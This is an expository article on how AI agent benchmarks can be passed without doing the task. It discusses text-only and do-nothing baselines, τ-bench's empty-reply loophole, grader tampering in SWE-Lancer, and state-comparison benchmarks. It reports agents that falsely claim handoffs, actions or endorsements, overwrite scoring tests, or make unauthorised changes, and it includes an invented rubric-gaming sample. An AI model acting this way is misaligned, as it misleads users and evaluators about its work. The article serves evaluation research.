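# Agent evaluations that a fluent language model can pass without doing the task

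## What agent evaluations check, and how text alone can satisfy them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps and can call tools. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as to read a file or change a booking, and outside software carries it out. The software returns a result, the model uses that result in its next output, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or the run reaches a limit. Developers build agents for customer support, programming, research and operating desktop software. They evaluate these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for scoring each attempt.

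Unlike a chatbot, which produces only its answer, an agent often produces a result somewhere else, such as a refund in a payment system, a corrected file or a reservation, and its answer describes that result. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks broader and harder, describes an agent that either sends a message or makes a tool call at each turn. Only the tool call lets the environment change or return an observation. The environment state is the state, at a given moment, of the files, databases and accounts that the agent can change. A side effect is a change that the agent's actions cause in that state, so the message "I have cancelled your order" has no side effect on the order.

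Many products combine several agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts, with its own instructions and context (the text a model receives as input when it produces its next output). In Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, each sub-agent also has its own tools and permissions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a sub-agent's tool calls and their results stay in its own conversation, and only its final message goes back to the parent agent. Unless the parent checks the work, it has only the sub-agent's description of it.

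A handoff transfers work from one agent to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes handoffs, in which a specialist agent takes over the conversation, from a design in which a manager agent calls specialists as tools and stays in charge of the reply. Handoffs also use a tool call. In an example from OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent hands off to a refund agent by calling a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The refund agent then receives the entire conversation so far, unless the developer filters it. Microsoft's framework also uses tool calls to transfer control (Microsoft, 2026).

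An agent can announce a handoff without making the call that performs it. In *Advice*, a question to the maintainers of OpenAI's agent software, the developer mica-c described a triage agent (the one that receives users and routes them) that wrote "I'll hand this off to the XY agent" but transferred nothing. In *How to make hand-off decisions more reliable?*, cipriangritto-nordra (2025) described a triage agent that handed off correctly at first. After five to ten messages, it began to handle requests itself, often inventing the process, although it lacked the tools to complete the task. The developer guessed that it was copying the specialist's earlier answers. Two complaints are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but someone who saw only the chat window could have thought the agents in either system were working together properly.

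### From a run to a score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, describes how these evaluations usually work. A task consists of inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between attempts. A program called the evaluation harness supplies the instructions and tools and records every step. The full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results, is the trajectory. One or more graders then assess the trial. A grader may be a few lines of code that compare strings or query a database, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answer or trajectory. Some benchmarks require every grader to pass the trial, while others add up weighted points. The harness then combines the results into the published figure.

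How trials are aggregated can change that figure substantially. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of independent trials. The chance that at least one of three trials succeeds, which evaluators write as pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Both numbers measure how consistently the agent satisfies the grader, not whether the grader is right. An agent that has found wording the grader always accepts scores 100% on both, so running more trials will not reveal the problem.

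### Three kinds of evidence

A grader can check the agent's final message, its trajectory, and the state of the environment at the end of the run. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) scores these separately as response, action and environment. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a booking agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

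The final message, the trajectory and the environment state differ in who writes them. The agent writes all of the final message. In the trajectory, it writes its own messages and tool calls, while outside software writes the tool results. It can change the environment state only by acting. A message in the trajectory saying that the agent read a contract is therefore only the agent's claim. A logged call that opened the file, followed by the file's contents, is stronger evidence because outside software returned those contents.

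Some benchmarks include this ranking in the instructions for their judge models. The judge in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of which values an agent's behaviour favours, must prioritise state changes and tool outputs and treat keywords alone as weak evidence. The judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026) can operate and inspect the software in a live environment where the run has already taken place, and is instructed not to rely solely on the text of the trajectory.

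A state check grades an agent by inspecting the state of the environment instead of the agent's words. *A Matter of TASTE* uses the common version, which compares the final state with a target state produced by a reference sequence of tool calls, and acknowledges that this ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, add that a result which looks correct can hide unsafe or invalid actions along the way, so there is reason to read the trajectory too. But the trajectory isn't enough on its own. It may contain the right call and still end in the wrong state, as the Korean benchmark paper points out, or it may reach the right state by a route that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's engineers found that graders which require a fixed order of tool calls break too easily. A check on results can also be too narrow. Claude Opus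 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

Prose can also become part of the environment state. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents, counts generated documents and reports among the products of a run, and notes that evaluators often have a stronger model grade them against a rubric. The existence of such a file proves only that the agent saved it. If the file says that someone checked all the invoices, that is still the agent's unverified claim, just as it would be in the chat.

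### Task validity and outcome validity

For a score to mean what its readers suppose, two conditions must hold, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, built a checklist for benchmark developers around them. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Together they form a chain of two equivalences:

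ability ⇔ task done ⇔ success reported

An error in either link can lower or raise the agent's score. Errors that lower it are easy to find because somebody complains. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then noticed several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%. Errors that raise the score, such as letting an agent pass by text alone, draw no complaints.

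### Passing by description

The central test is short. A criterion can be passed by description if some agent that makes no tool calls satisfies it.

The test applies to the criterion, not to any particular run. An agent may have done everything properly and still have earned a point that a paragraph of text would also have earned. The hypothetical agent must start from the same instructions as the real one, without the answer key. Otherwise every question with a one-line answer would count as passable by text alone, since some possible text contains that line. Lucky guesses remain possible, so Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark developers to choose answers too complex to guess and to make sure that an agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer. A rubric with several points is passable by description only if a single hypothetical agent could satisfy all of them at once.

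Evaluators can run the test on two control agents: a text-only baseline, which has no tools and can only write about the task, and a do-nothing baseline, which returns immediately without acting. If either passes, the test can be passed without doing the task. If both fail, the result is less conclusive, because more inventive writing might still pass.

A criterion that text alone can satisfy is sometimes appropriate. Anthropic's evaluation of web search, for example, included questions such as who founded Apple, which the model should answer without searching. But meeting such a criterion is not evidence that the agent acted. A criterion that requires one tool call can also be unsound, as the saved report about the invoices shows.

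### An invented contract team

Imagine a bakery that must decide whether to renew its contract with a flour supplier. The contract is in a folder and the past invoices are in an accounting program. The bakery tries a system whose vendor sells it as a team of three agents, a planner, a lawyer and a bookkeeper, with tools to open both. A judge model reads the final message and awards one point for each of the following:

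1. The message names three specialists.
2. Each specialist has a distinct tone.
3. The specialists disagree at least once.
4. The message announces a handoff.
5. A recommendation follows.

Now suppose that a single language model, without tools and without having seen the contract, writes this:

> I have brought in Nora, our planner, Felix, our lawyer, and Ines, our bookkeeper. Nora wants this settled before the current term runs out, with no gaps and no surprises. Felix respectfully counsels caution, as the liability provisions appear to favour the supplier. Ines thinks Felix is fussing. The prices are fine, and dithering costs money too. I am now handing the file to Felix for a final review of the wording. We recommend renewing for one year, provided that the supplier accepts a cap on its price increases.

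The first sentence earns the first point. The terse planner, the formal lawyer and the impatient bookkeeper earn the second, and the argument over caution earns the third. The announcement about Felix earns the fourth, although the same model goes straight on to the recommendation without any review. The last sentence earns the fifth, for a score of five out of five. Nothing in the text comes from the contract or the invoices, so the bakery could use it unchanged for a different contract, such as one for cardboard boxes.

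The rubric also penalises systems that work. Three separate agents that read the documents and agree lose the third point, and a system that transfers control without telling the user loses the fourth. Which of the two validity conditions fails depends on how the task is defined. If the task was to have three agents examine the contract and the accounts, outcome validity fails because the judge reported success for work that no agent did. If the task was only to produce a recommendation in three voices, the system did it, but task validity fails because a system can do that without being a team of agents. A better rubric would need points that a system can earn only by opening the files and actually transferring control.

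### Tampering, wrong answers and false reports

Tampering with the grader requires action, unlike passing by description. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, allows such tampering. The agent can reach the password-protected archive that holds the scoring tests, and can list and overwrite its contents without the password. It can replace the tests with a trivial statement such as 1 = 1 and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Such an agent makes tool calls and alters files, so developers can stop it by putting the tests out of reach. Isolating the grader would not lower the score of the text from the bakery, which involves no tool calls or altered files.

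Doing a task badly is different from not doing it. If an agent opens the contract and misreads the notice period, a competent grader will fail it, though graders sometimes miss such errors. Zhu and colleagues note that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, a faulty patch can pass because the tests don't cover unusual cases. This also breaks outcome validity, but the agent did write a patch, and the problem can be fixed with better tests of the patch.

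The bakery's text also contains false statements about what the system did. Such a statement is an overclaim if it reports work that the agent's trajectory shows it did not do, and a false success if it claims completion that the environment state contradicts. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, lists close equivalents of both as errors: claimed actions that are missing from the record, and claims of completion that the evidence refutes. It classifies both as hallucination.

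Neither kind requires an intention to deceive. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of such errors, describes agents that call an outdated or invalid tool and wrongly assume the call succeeded. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky reviewed the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals with their own computers. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rejection from the charity Heifer International in its notes, next to another agent's claim that Heifer's reply counted as "social proof". It later wrote in emails that Heifer had validated the agents' tool. Across 16 models, Tekofsky found no case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it meant to lie and then did so, and she declined to call the falsehoods lies.

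However, the absence of incriminating statements in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The same document classifies false reports of completed actions, tool access and verification as deception, while *Agent-Diff* classifies them as hallucination. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke such reports, Sol's rate was four times Astra's at the highest reasoning setting. The two labels imply different things about the model's motives, but an evaluator can count false reports under either label by comparing each claim with the tool calls and the environment state.

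## A customer-service benchmark that an agent could pass by doing nothing

If the right response to a request is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing passes a check of the final state. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, contained enough tasks like this for a do-nothing agent to outscore a leading model of 2024.

*τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, describes 50 tasks for an airline and 115 for an online shop. In each task, a language model plays a customer. Its instructions, which the agent cannot see, describe who the customer is, what they want and which options they prefer. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools. The airline has 13 tools, six of which change the database of users, flights and reservations. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

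At the end of the conversation, the grader multiplies two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The action score is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, which the developers define by listing the changes the agent should make. The output score is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text the task requires, however the rest is worded. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must register the return, make no other change, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages.

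This design lets two good agents hold quite different conversations and both pass, and comparing databases is fast and gives the same result every time. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a score of 1 may not be enough to show success. For example, an agent could process a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires, and still score 1.

### Why an empty reply passes

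Suppose a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that they bought three days ago. The airline's policy forbids cancelling such tickets more than 24 hours after booking, so the agent should refuse. An agent that returns an empty reply passes as follows:

1. The developers' list of changes is empty, because the agent should change nothing. The target is therefore the database as it stood at the start.
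2. The agent makes no tool calls, so the database stays the same. It matches the target, and the action score is 1.
3. The task requires no particular text. No required text can be missing, even from an empty reply, so the output score is 1.
4. The final score is 1 × 1 = 1.

The agent has not read the policy, looked up the ticket or told the customer anything. Under the same rule, several other agents would get the same score:

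| What the agent does | Change in the database | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, finds the fare and booking date, and explains why it must refuse | None | 1 |
| Refuses without looking anything up | None | 1 |
| Tells the customer that it has cancelled the ticket, but does not cancel it | None | 1 |
| Returns an empty reply | None | 1 |
| Cancels the ticket | Cancellation | 0 |

Agents that cancel tickets against the policy do fail the task, which matters for a system with access to bookings. But an agent that gives a reasoned refusal gets the same score as one that does nothing or one that falsely claims to have cancelled the ticket.

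Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without knowing any airline rules, but in their item-by-item assessment they deduct the points under outcome validity. As with the bakery's rubric, the right label depends on how we define the task. Here, the task could be to leave the booking alone or to examine the request and refuse it.

### The do-nothing baseline

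In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. In the original experiments, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored about 35% and 61%. An agent that does nothing should score zero, but this one passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks. Its three-point lead over the GPT-4o agent on those tasks amounts to one or two tasks, which is too small to show that it was better.

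Another weakness affected 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks. In these, the grader searched the agent's messages for text that appeared verbatim in the database, so an agent could pass by pasting the entire database into its reply. This raised the airline score an agent could get without solving any tasks to 40%. Unlike passing by description, this requires access to the records, but the agent still doesn't have to work out which record answers the customer's question.

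The quality control that Yao and colleagues describe was unlikely to find either problem. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, and checked every task with a zero or low success rate. This is a good way to find tasks that are ambiguous or impossible, but not tasks that are too easy to pass.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate websites. Some of its questions have no answer, and their answer key is "N/A". A judge model accepted an empty reply to these questions as correct, so an agent could pass without opening a page. When WebArena searched a reply for the right answer, it also ignored any irrelevant text around it. Zhu and colleagues estimated that WebArena's flaws in matching and judging answers inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

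In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of the same researchers had built, the grader for one kind of database attack checked whether a particular command appeared in the database's log. But the command could appear there without having run, so agents could pass by including it anywhere in a request. This inflated scores by 32.5%. The log is part of the environment and outside software writes it, but here it contained text that the agent had chosen, so it was no better evidence that the command ran than the agent's own statement.

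### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues call their checklist for developers the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won academic awards, as well as on earlier reports of faults and their own experience as developers. It covers reporting as well as the two kinds of validity, and a benchmark gets one point for each item that it satisfies. In addition to the items on guessable answers and on listing every answer, it includes the following:

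- The target state should be complex enough that a trivial change cannot produce it.
- The grader should check the parts of the environment that ought to stay the same, as well as those that ought to change.
- The developers should publish the scores of trivial agents and of a baseline that does not use AI, such as human experts.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight were published without any acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. At least seven, including τ-bench, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, had no published score for a trivial agent, although a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run.

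These counts show that flaws are common, but they don't measure how serious the flaws are. Every item has the same weight, so a benchmark loses one point whether it has one guessable answer or fifty. The item on trivial states also offers no direct remedy for refusals. Developers can make the target of a booking task more complex, but a correct refusal will always leave the database unchanged, so they need other evidence that the agent refused for a good reason. Under the checklist, developers who cannot remove a flaw should estimate its effect and explain how to interpret the scores.

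### Correcting a score for the floor

The share of tasks that a do-nothing agent passes is a floor under the benchmark's scores. Call this share f. For any other agent, let p be its success rate on those tasks and q its success rate on the rest. Its overall score S is then

S = f·p + (1 − f)·q

which gives

q = (S − f·p) / (1 − f)

If an agent scores 0.60 on the airline tasks, where f = 0.38, and passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes (p = 1), then its success rate on the tasks that require action is q = (0.60 − 0.38)/0.62 ≈ 0.35. On the shop tasks, where f = 0.06, the same overall score gives q ≈ 0.57 under the same assumption, so the correction is much smaller.

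However, 0.35 is the lowest possible value of q. If the agent fails some of the tasks in the floor, q must be higher for it to reach 0.60. With p = 0.5, for example, q is 0.66. GPT-4o must have failed some of the tasks in the floor, because with S = 0.35 and p = 1 the formula gives a negative success rate on the other tasks. It can have passed at most 0.35/0.38, or 92%, of the tasks that an empty reply passes, even if it failed all the others.

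Failures of this kind were common in a later experiment. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 58 of 300 airline conversations without extra safeguards (19.3%), the agent changed the database although the task called for no change. This error is possible only in tasks that call for no change, so the failure rate on those tasks was higher, and nearly 40% if they made up half of the 50 tasks. In the shop conversations, the agents made the same error only 0.8% of the time. Im suggests this is because few of the shop tasks require a refusal.

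It is therefore better to report p and q separately than to publish one corrected number. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 38 call for no change:

| | Passed, of 38 that call for no change | Passed, of 62 others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 38 (100%) | 22 (35%) | 60% |
| Eager agent | 16 (42%) | 44 (71%) | 60% |
| Do-nothing agent | 38 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 38% |

The cautious agent often fails to help customers, while the eager agent often does things the policy forbids. An airline would need to know which one it was getting, but both have the same overall score. The separate figures also make the do-nothing agent easy to recognise.

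Im similarly sorts conversations by whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. The four categories are correct actions, missed actions, correct refusals and premature commitments (changes the agent should not have made). The method needs the answer key only to determine whether each task called for a change. It does not check whether the agent made the right change, so a full comparison of the databases is still necessary.

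### Repairs since 2024

The 2024 scores are out of date, and the benchmark has changed several times. *τ²-Bench* (2025) used verified versions of the airline and shop tasks and added a telecoms domain, where the agent and the customer can both operate the system. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of evaluations, lists GPT-5's scores as 58% on the airline tasks, 83% on shop and 94% on telecoms.

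In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which added banking and voice tasks and repaired many existing ones. The repairs corrected wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the criteria for success. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, attributes many of the repairs to outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and to suggestions from other developers, including several from Anthropic. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports more than 75 fixes to airline and shop tasks.

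Researchers at Princeton removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard uses 26 of the original 50 tasks. The other 24 had wrong answer keys, keys that contradicted the policy, ambiguous descriptions, or past dates that made the request impossible. The highest accuracy is 83.1% on the 26 tasks and 58.8% on all 50, which are listed in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

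Princeton's reasons for removing tasks did not include the possibility of passing them with an empty reply. Most of the faults it listed would make a good agent fail, and correcting them can even raise the score of an agent that does nothing. For example, if an answer key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids, the correct response after the fix is to refuse, and an agent that does nothing passes.

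### Whether a refusal now requires a lookup

The benchmark now appears harder to pass by doing nothing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested τ²-bench's official grader on 146 airline and banking tasks, citing the March 2026 release. For each task, they generated variants of the reference solution: one that did nothing, some that left out a step or contained a slightly wrong value, and some that added a harmless lookup. The grader should accept the reference solution and the harmless variants and reject the others. It did this on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one faulty variant, and caught only 53% of the faulty variants on average.

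The remaining 24 were all airline tasks in which the reference solution does not change the database. An agent that did nothing earned full marks on 23 of them, or 46% of the domain's 50 tasks, compared with the 38% that Zhu and colleagues reported for the original benchmark. An agent that scores 0.60 overall may therefore succeed on as few as 26% of the other 27 tasks.

Airline refusals still do not require evidence that the agent looked up the case. The grader can check for expected tool calls, but each task specifies which checks count towards its score, and that check does not count on these 24 tasks. The only remaining check is for required text in the agent's messages, and 23 of the tasks require none.

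The newer domains are harder to pass by doing nothing. The do-nothing run failed every banking task that Zhang and colleagues audited. In the telecoms domain, some faults cannot be fixed, and according to *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the code, the agent must then transfer the customer to a human. An empty reply does not meet this requirement, but an agent that immediately transferred every customer would meet it without diagnosing anything.

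Requiring a lookup in the airline tasks would also have drawbacks. If the grader checks that the agent opened a reservation by its number, it may fail an agent that found the same facts another way. A recorded lookup also does not prove that the agent used the result. The grader could instead look for a hard-to-guess fact from the reservation in the reply, such as the exact time of booking. The fare class would be easier to guess because airlines have only a few.

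Another option is to score tasks in pairs. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, scores tasks that call for action jointly with tasks that call for restraint. The agent may discover the reason for restraint only by using its tools. For the airline, two customers could send identical requests to cancel basic economy tickets, one bought 20 hours ago and the other three days ago. The agent can find out when each ticket was bought only from the reservation. If an agent must handle both requests correctly to get any credit, one that always refuses or always cancels scores zero. An agent that chose at random would still pass a quarter of the pairs. With four versions of each request, two of each kind, it would pass one set in sixteen.

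## Benchmarks that compare records before and after the agent acts

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with an invented case in which a hotel guest asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. A grader that read only the reply could pass the agent. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's testing software, checks the booking instead. The task requires a change to the records, so an agent that does nothing fails, whereas doing nothing can pass the τ-bench airline tasks in which the agent should refuse the request.

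### How a state comparison works

Evaluators run these tests on a copy of the software, where mistakes harm nobody. ThinkingBox and *Agent-Diff* follow much the same procedure:

1. The evaluator loads a fixed set of records and takes a snapshot of them.
2. The agent works on the task. It can change the records only through the interfaces that the evaluator provides.
3. When the agent stops, the evaluator takes a second snapshot.
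4. A program compares the two snapshots and lists every record that the run added, deleted or modified.
5. The program checks the list for the changes that the task requires.
6. It then looks for forbidden changes, which usually means anything else on the list. It skips fields that the software updates by itself, such as the time of the last edit.
7. The evaluator discards the environment, so that the next attempt starts from the original records.

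Let D be the set of changes on the list, R the set of required changes and I the set of changes that the program ignores. Under the strictest rule, a run passes if

R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ I

The left half is false if the agent didn't make a required change, and the right half is false if it changed something it should have left alone.

The reset matters because leftover records can let an agent pass without doing anything. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that built the reference solution in the database to work out the target, then left it there. This didn't affect the benchmark's own software, which did not read the database again. But the researchers' separate program did read it again, and credited the agent with the reference solution. Until the researchers fixed the fault, an agent that made no changes and only said goodbye passed the database check.

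Trivedi and colleagues published AppWorld, an early benchmark of this kind, in 2024. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models, AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo, with records for about 100 users. For each of its 750 tasks, the developers wrote assertions by hand, which are statements about the final database. An agent passes a task only if all of them are true.

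The grading program has to read the records themselves, because a tool's reply can be wrong about them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), researchers saved AppWorld runs midway and restored them exactly all 260 times. They then continued the runs under four conditions, combining a tool reply that reported a change as successful or failed with a database that did or did not contain the change. In two of the four, the reply contradicted the database.

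MedAgentBench, a test on simulated health records, is designed so that an agent can be told a change succeeded when the records are unchanged. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) explains that the agent can read the records, but the software checks only the format of a requested change before reporting success, and never applies it. Comparing the records before and after a run therefore can't show whether the agent did the task.

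### A difference table

One task in *Agent-Diff* uses a replica of Box, a file storage service. The user says there are two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder. The agent should delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina.

Suppose that the correctly filed copy is file 12, the misfiled copy is file 31, and the root folder also holds a staff rota, file 47. After one imaginary run, the comparison looks like this:

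| Record | Before | After | Status of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 12, tags | None | Latin_America | Required |
| File 12, last edit | 09:00 | 14:05 | Ignored |
| File 31 | Present | Absent | Required |
| File 47 | Present | Absent | Unexplained |

The agent did both things the user asked for, but it also deleted the rota. *Agent-Diff* gives a task zero points if any change remains unexplained, so this run scores 0 out of 2. Without the last row, it would score 2 out of 2. If the agent had deleted file 31 but forgotten the tag, it would have earned one point but would not have passed the task. If it had mixed up the copies, deleting file 12 and tagging file 31, it would have scored zero. An agent that only wrote that it had tidied the files would also score zero.

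However, neither required change shows that the agent read file 12. A text about Argentina's economic crisis almost certainly mentions Argentina, so an agent could add the tag without opening the file and get full marks. The task would test reading better if the right tag depended on a detail found only in the text.

### Task counts and scores

*Agent-Diff* has 224 tasks in replicas of Box, Slack, Google Calendar and the project management service Linear. Nine models, most of them inexpensive or openly available, scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 without documentation for the services. These scores include partial credit, and the models fully completed between 29% and 76% of the tasks.

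*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) has 44 tasks set in replicas of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Twenty ordinary tasks test whether the agent gets the work done, and 24 safety tasks also give it an opportunity to do harm, for example by sending confidential figures to an outsider. Agents given instructions for the services and a set of general rules completed 39 to 64% of the ordinary tasks and took harmful actions in 7 to 33% of attempts at the safety tasks.

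*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, the task set that goes with ThinkingBox. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support, and each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average pass rate, 66.5%, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%.

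In most failed runs, a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover. On average, only 2.9% of failures came from agents that looked up the necessary information but never tried to make the required change, as in the quiet-room example. In another 10.3%, the agent changed the records incorrectly. A check that only confirmed that the agent had called a tool to change something could miss these errors.

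### Changes that nobody asked for

The benchmarks differ in how they treat additional changes and tasks with several good solutions:

| Benchmark | Additional changes | Several valid end states |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Its tests look for collateral changes | Its tests accept alternative solutions |
| *Agent-Diff* | Any unexplained change reduces the task's score to zero | Conditions may cover only part of a record, such as a phrase in a message |
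| ClawsBench | Harmful changes can reduce the score of a safety task to −1 | Graders check particular properties, such as an email's recipient |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | Any additional lasting change fails the task | Each task has one correct end state |

*Agent-Diff*'s rule is simple, but it gives a stray deletion the same score as a complete failure, even if the agent met eight of ten requirements. In ClawsBench's safety tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 0 and only a harmful action takes it below that, so the score distinguishes an unhelpful agent from a dangerous one.

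An agent can have a low rate of harmful actions because it is too weak to do any harm. Without the instructions and rules, the six models that Li, Choe and colleagues tested in one common setup took harmful actions in at most 4% of attempts, but completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. The researchers therefore report both how often an agent causes harm and how often it completes a safety task without causing harm.

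*Δτ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark whose tools change between versions, has a looser rule. A run succeeds if the agent's changes include all the required ones, so only the left half of the formula has to be true. The agent that deleted the staff rota would therefore pass.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents reach the goal and also do something without permission. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares every successful change with that list. Across 11 models, 89.2% of runs met the goal, and 12.8% of those included an unauthorised change. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal ticket.

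However, about three quarters of these cases come from 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "the Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one the user means before it changes anything. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as having met the goal. The other 156 tasks give a better estimate of how often an agent does what the user asked but also makes an unauthorised change. This happened in only 4.1% of the runs that met the goal.

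### More than one right result

A benchmark that accepts only one final state of the records can also fail an agent that did well. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives an example from τ-bench, in which a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a basic economy ticket. The policy allowed neither. GPT-5 refused both, then found another flight and offered to book it, which the policy did allow, and the customer accepted.

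Under the answer key, the agent should only have refused requests, so any change to the database, including the new booking, would have failed the run. The agent passed by accident, because the simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no turn to make the booking. *Agent-Diff* describes τ-bench as unable to detect unrelated changes, but in this case τ-bench would have detected the booking and wrongly penalised it.

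ThinkingBox-Bench avoids this problem by leaving out tasks with several defensible solutions. This makes the grading clearer but removes the cases in which an employee would have to use judgement. The alternative is to check only the properties that matter, as *Agent-Diff* does when it looks for a phrase instead of an exact message. When a check ignores a detail, more good solutions pass, but so do solutions with mistakes in that detail.

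### Reaching the right result in a forbidden way

As the developers of τ-bench acknowledged, an agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct state. Cao and colleagues estimated how common such successes are. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and shop tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 also served as the judge model. It read the policy, the answer key and the full conversation, and it checked six things:

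- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether the agent described the policy correctly
- whether its claims about its actions matched its tool calls
- whether it reported data from the tools correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one of these checks. Cao and colleagues call these runs corrupt successes. In one, a customer changing a flight wanted the refund as a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and Kimi-K2-Thinking switched to a gift card without asking. The final database matched the target, so the run received full marks. The agent had also told the customer that one flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool's output gave 11 p.m.

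The gift card is an example of a forbidden route, while the wrong departure time is a false statement. The headline range counts both, so it overstates how often agents got the right result by breaking a rule. The airline results allow a narrower estimate. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 corrupt successes on those tasks by hand, and 50 involved an action or decision against the policy. Those 50 were roughly 17% of the three models' airline successes, which totaled about 296. That figure still includes some improper offers that the agent never carried out.

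The manual review confirmed about 94 to 95% of the judge's findings. But it covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Excluding the corrupt successes also moved Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3 in the shop tasks. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 61% to 27%, while Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16%.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes false successes, which a state check catches, from corrupt successes, which it misses.

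### Work that leaves the records unchanged

Many useful tasks do not change a database. If the bakery from the first section asks for advice on its flour contract, the records look the same whether the agent read the contract or invented the advice. The same is true of a review that an agent delivers in a chat.

The agent can also make the right change and describe it wrongly. On 477 of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, the grader doesn't check the final message, so an agent could process the correct refund, tell the customer the wrong amount and still pass. Li, Ko and colleagues accept this because a judge model might not grade the same message consistently. They use a judge model only for the other 30 tasks, where it answers a narrow question, such as whether the reply in the quiet-room task makes clear that the room depends on availability.

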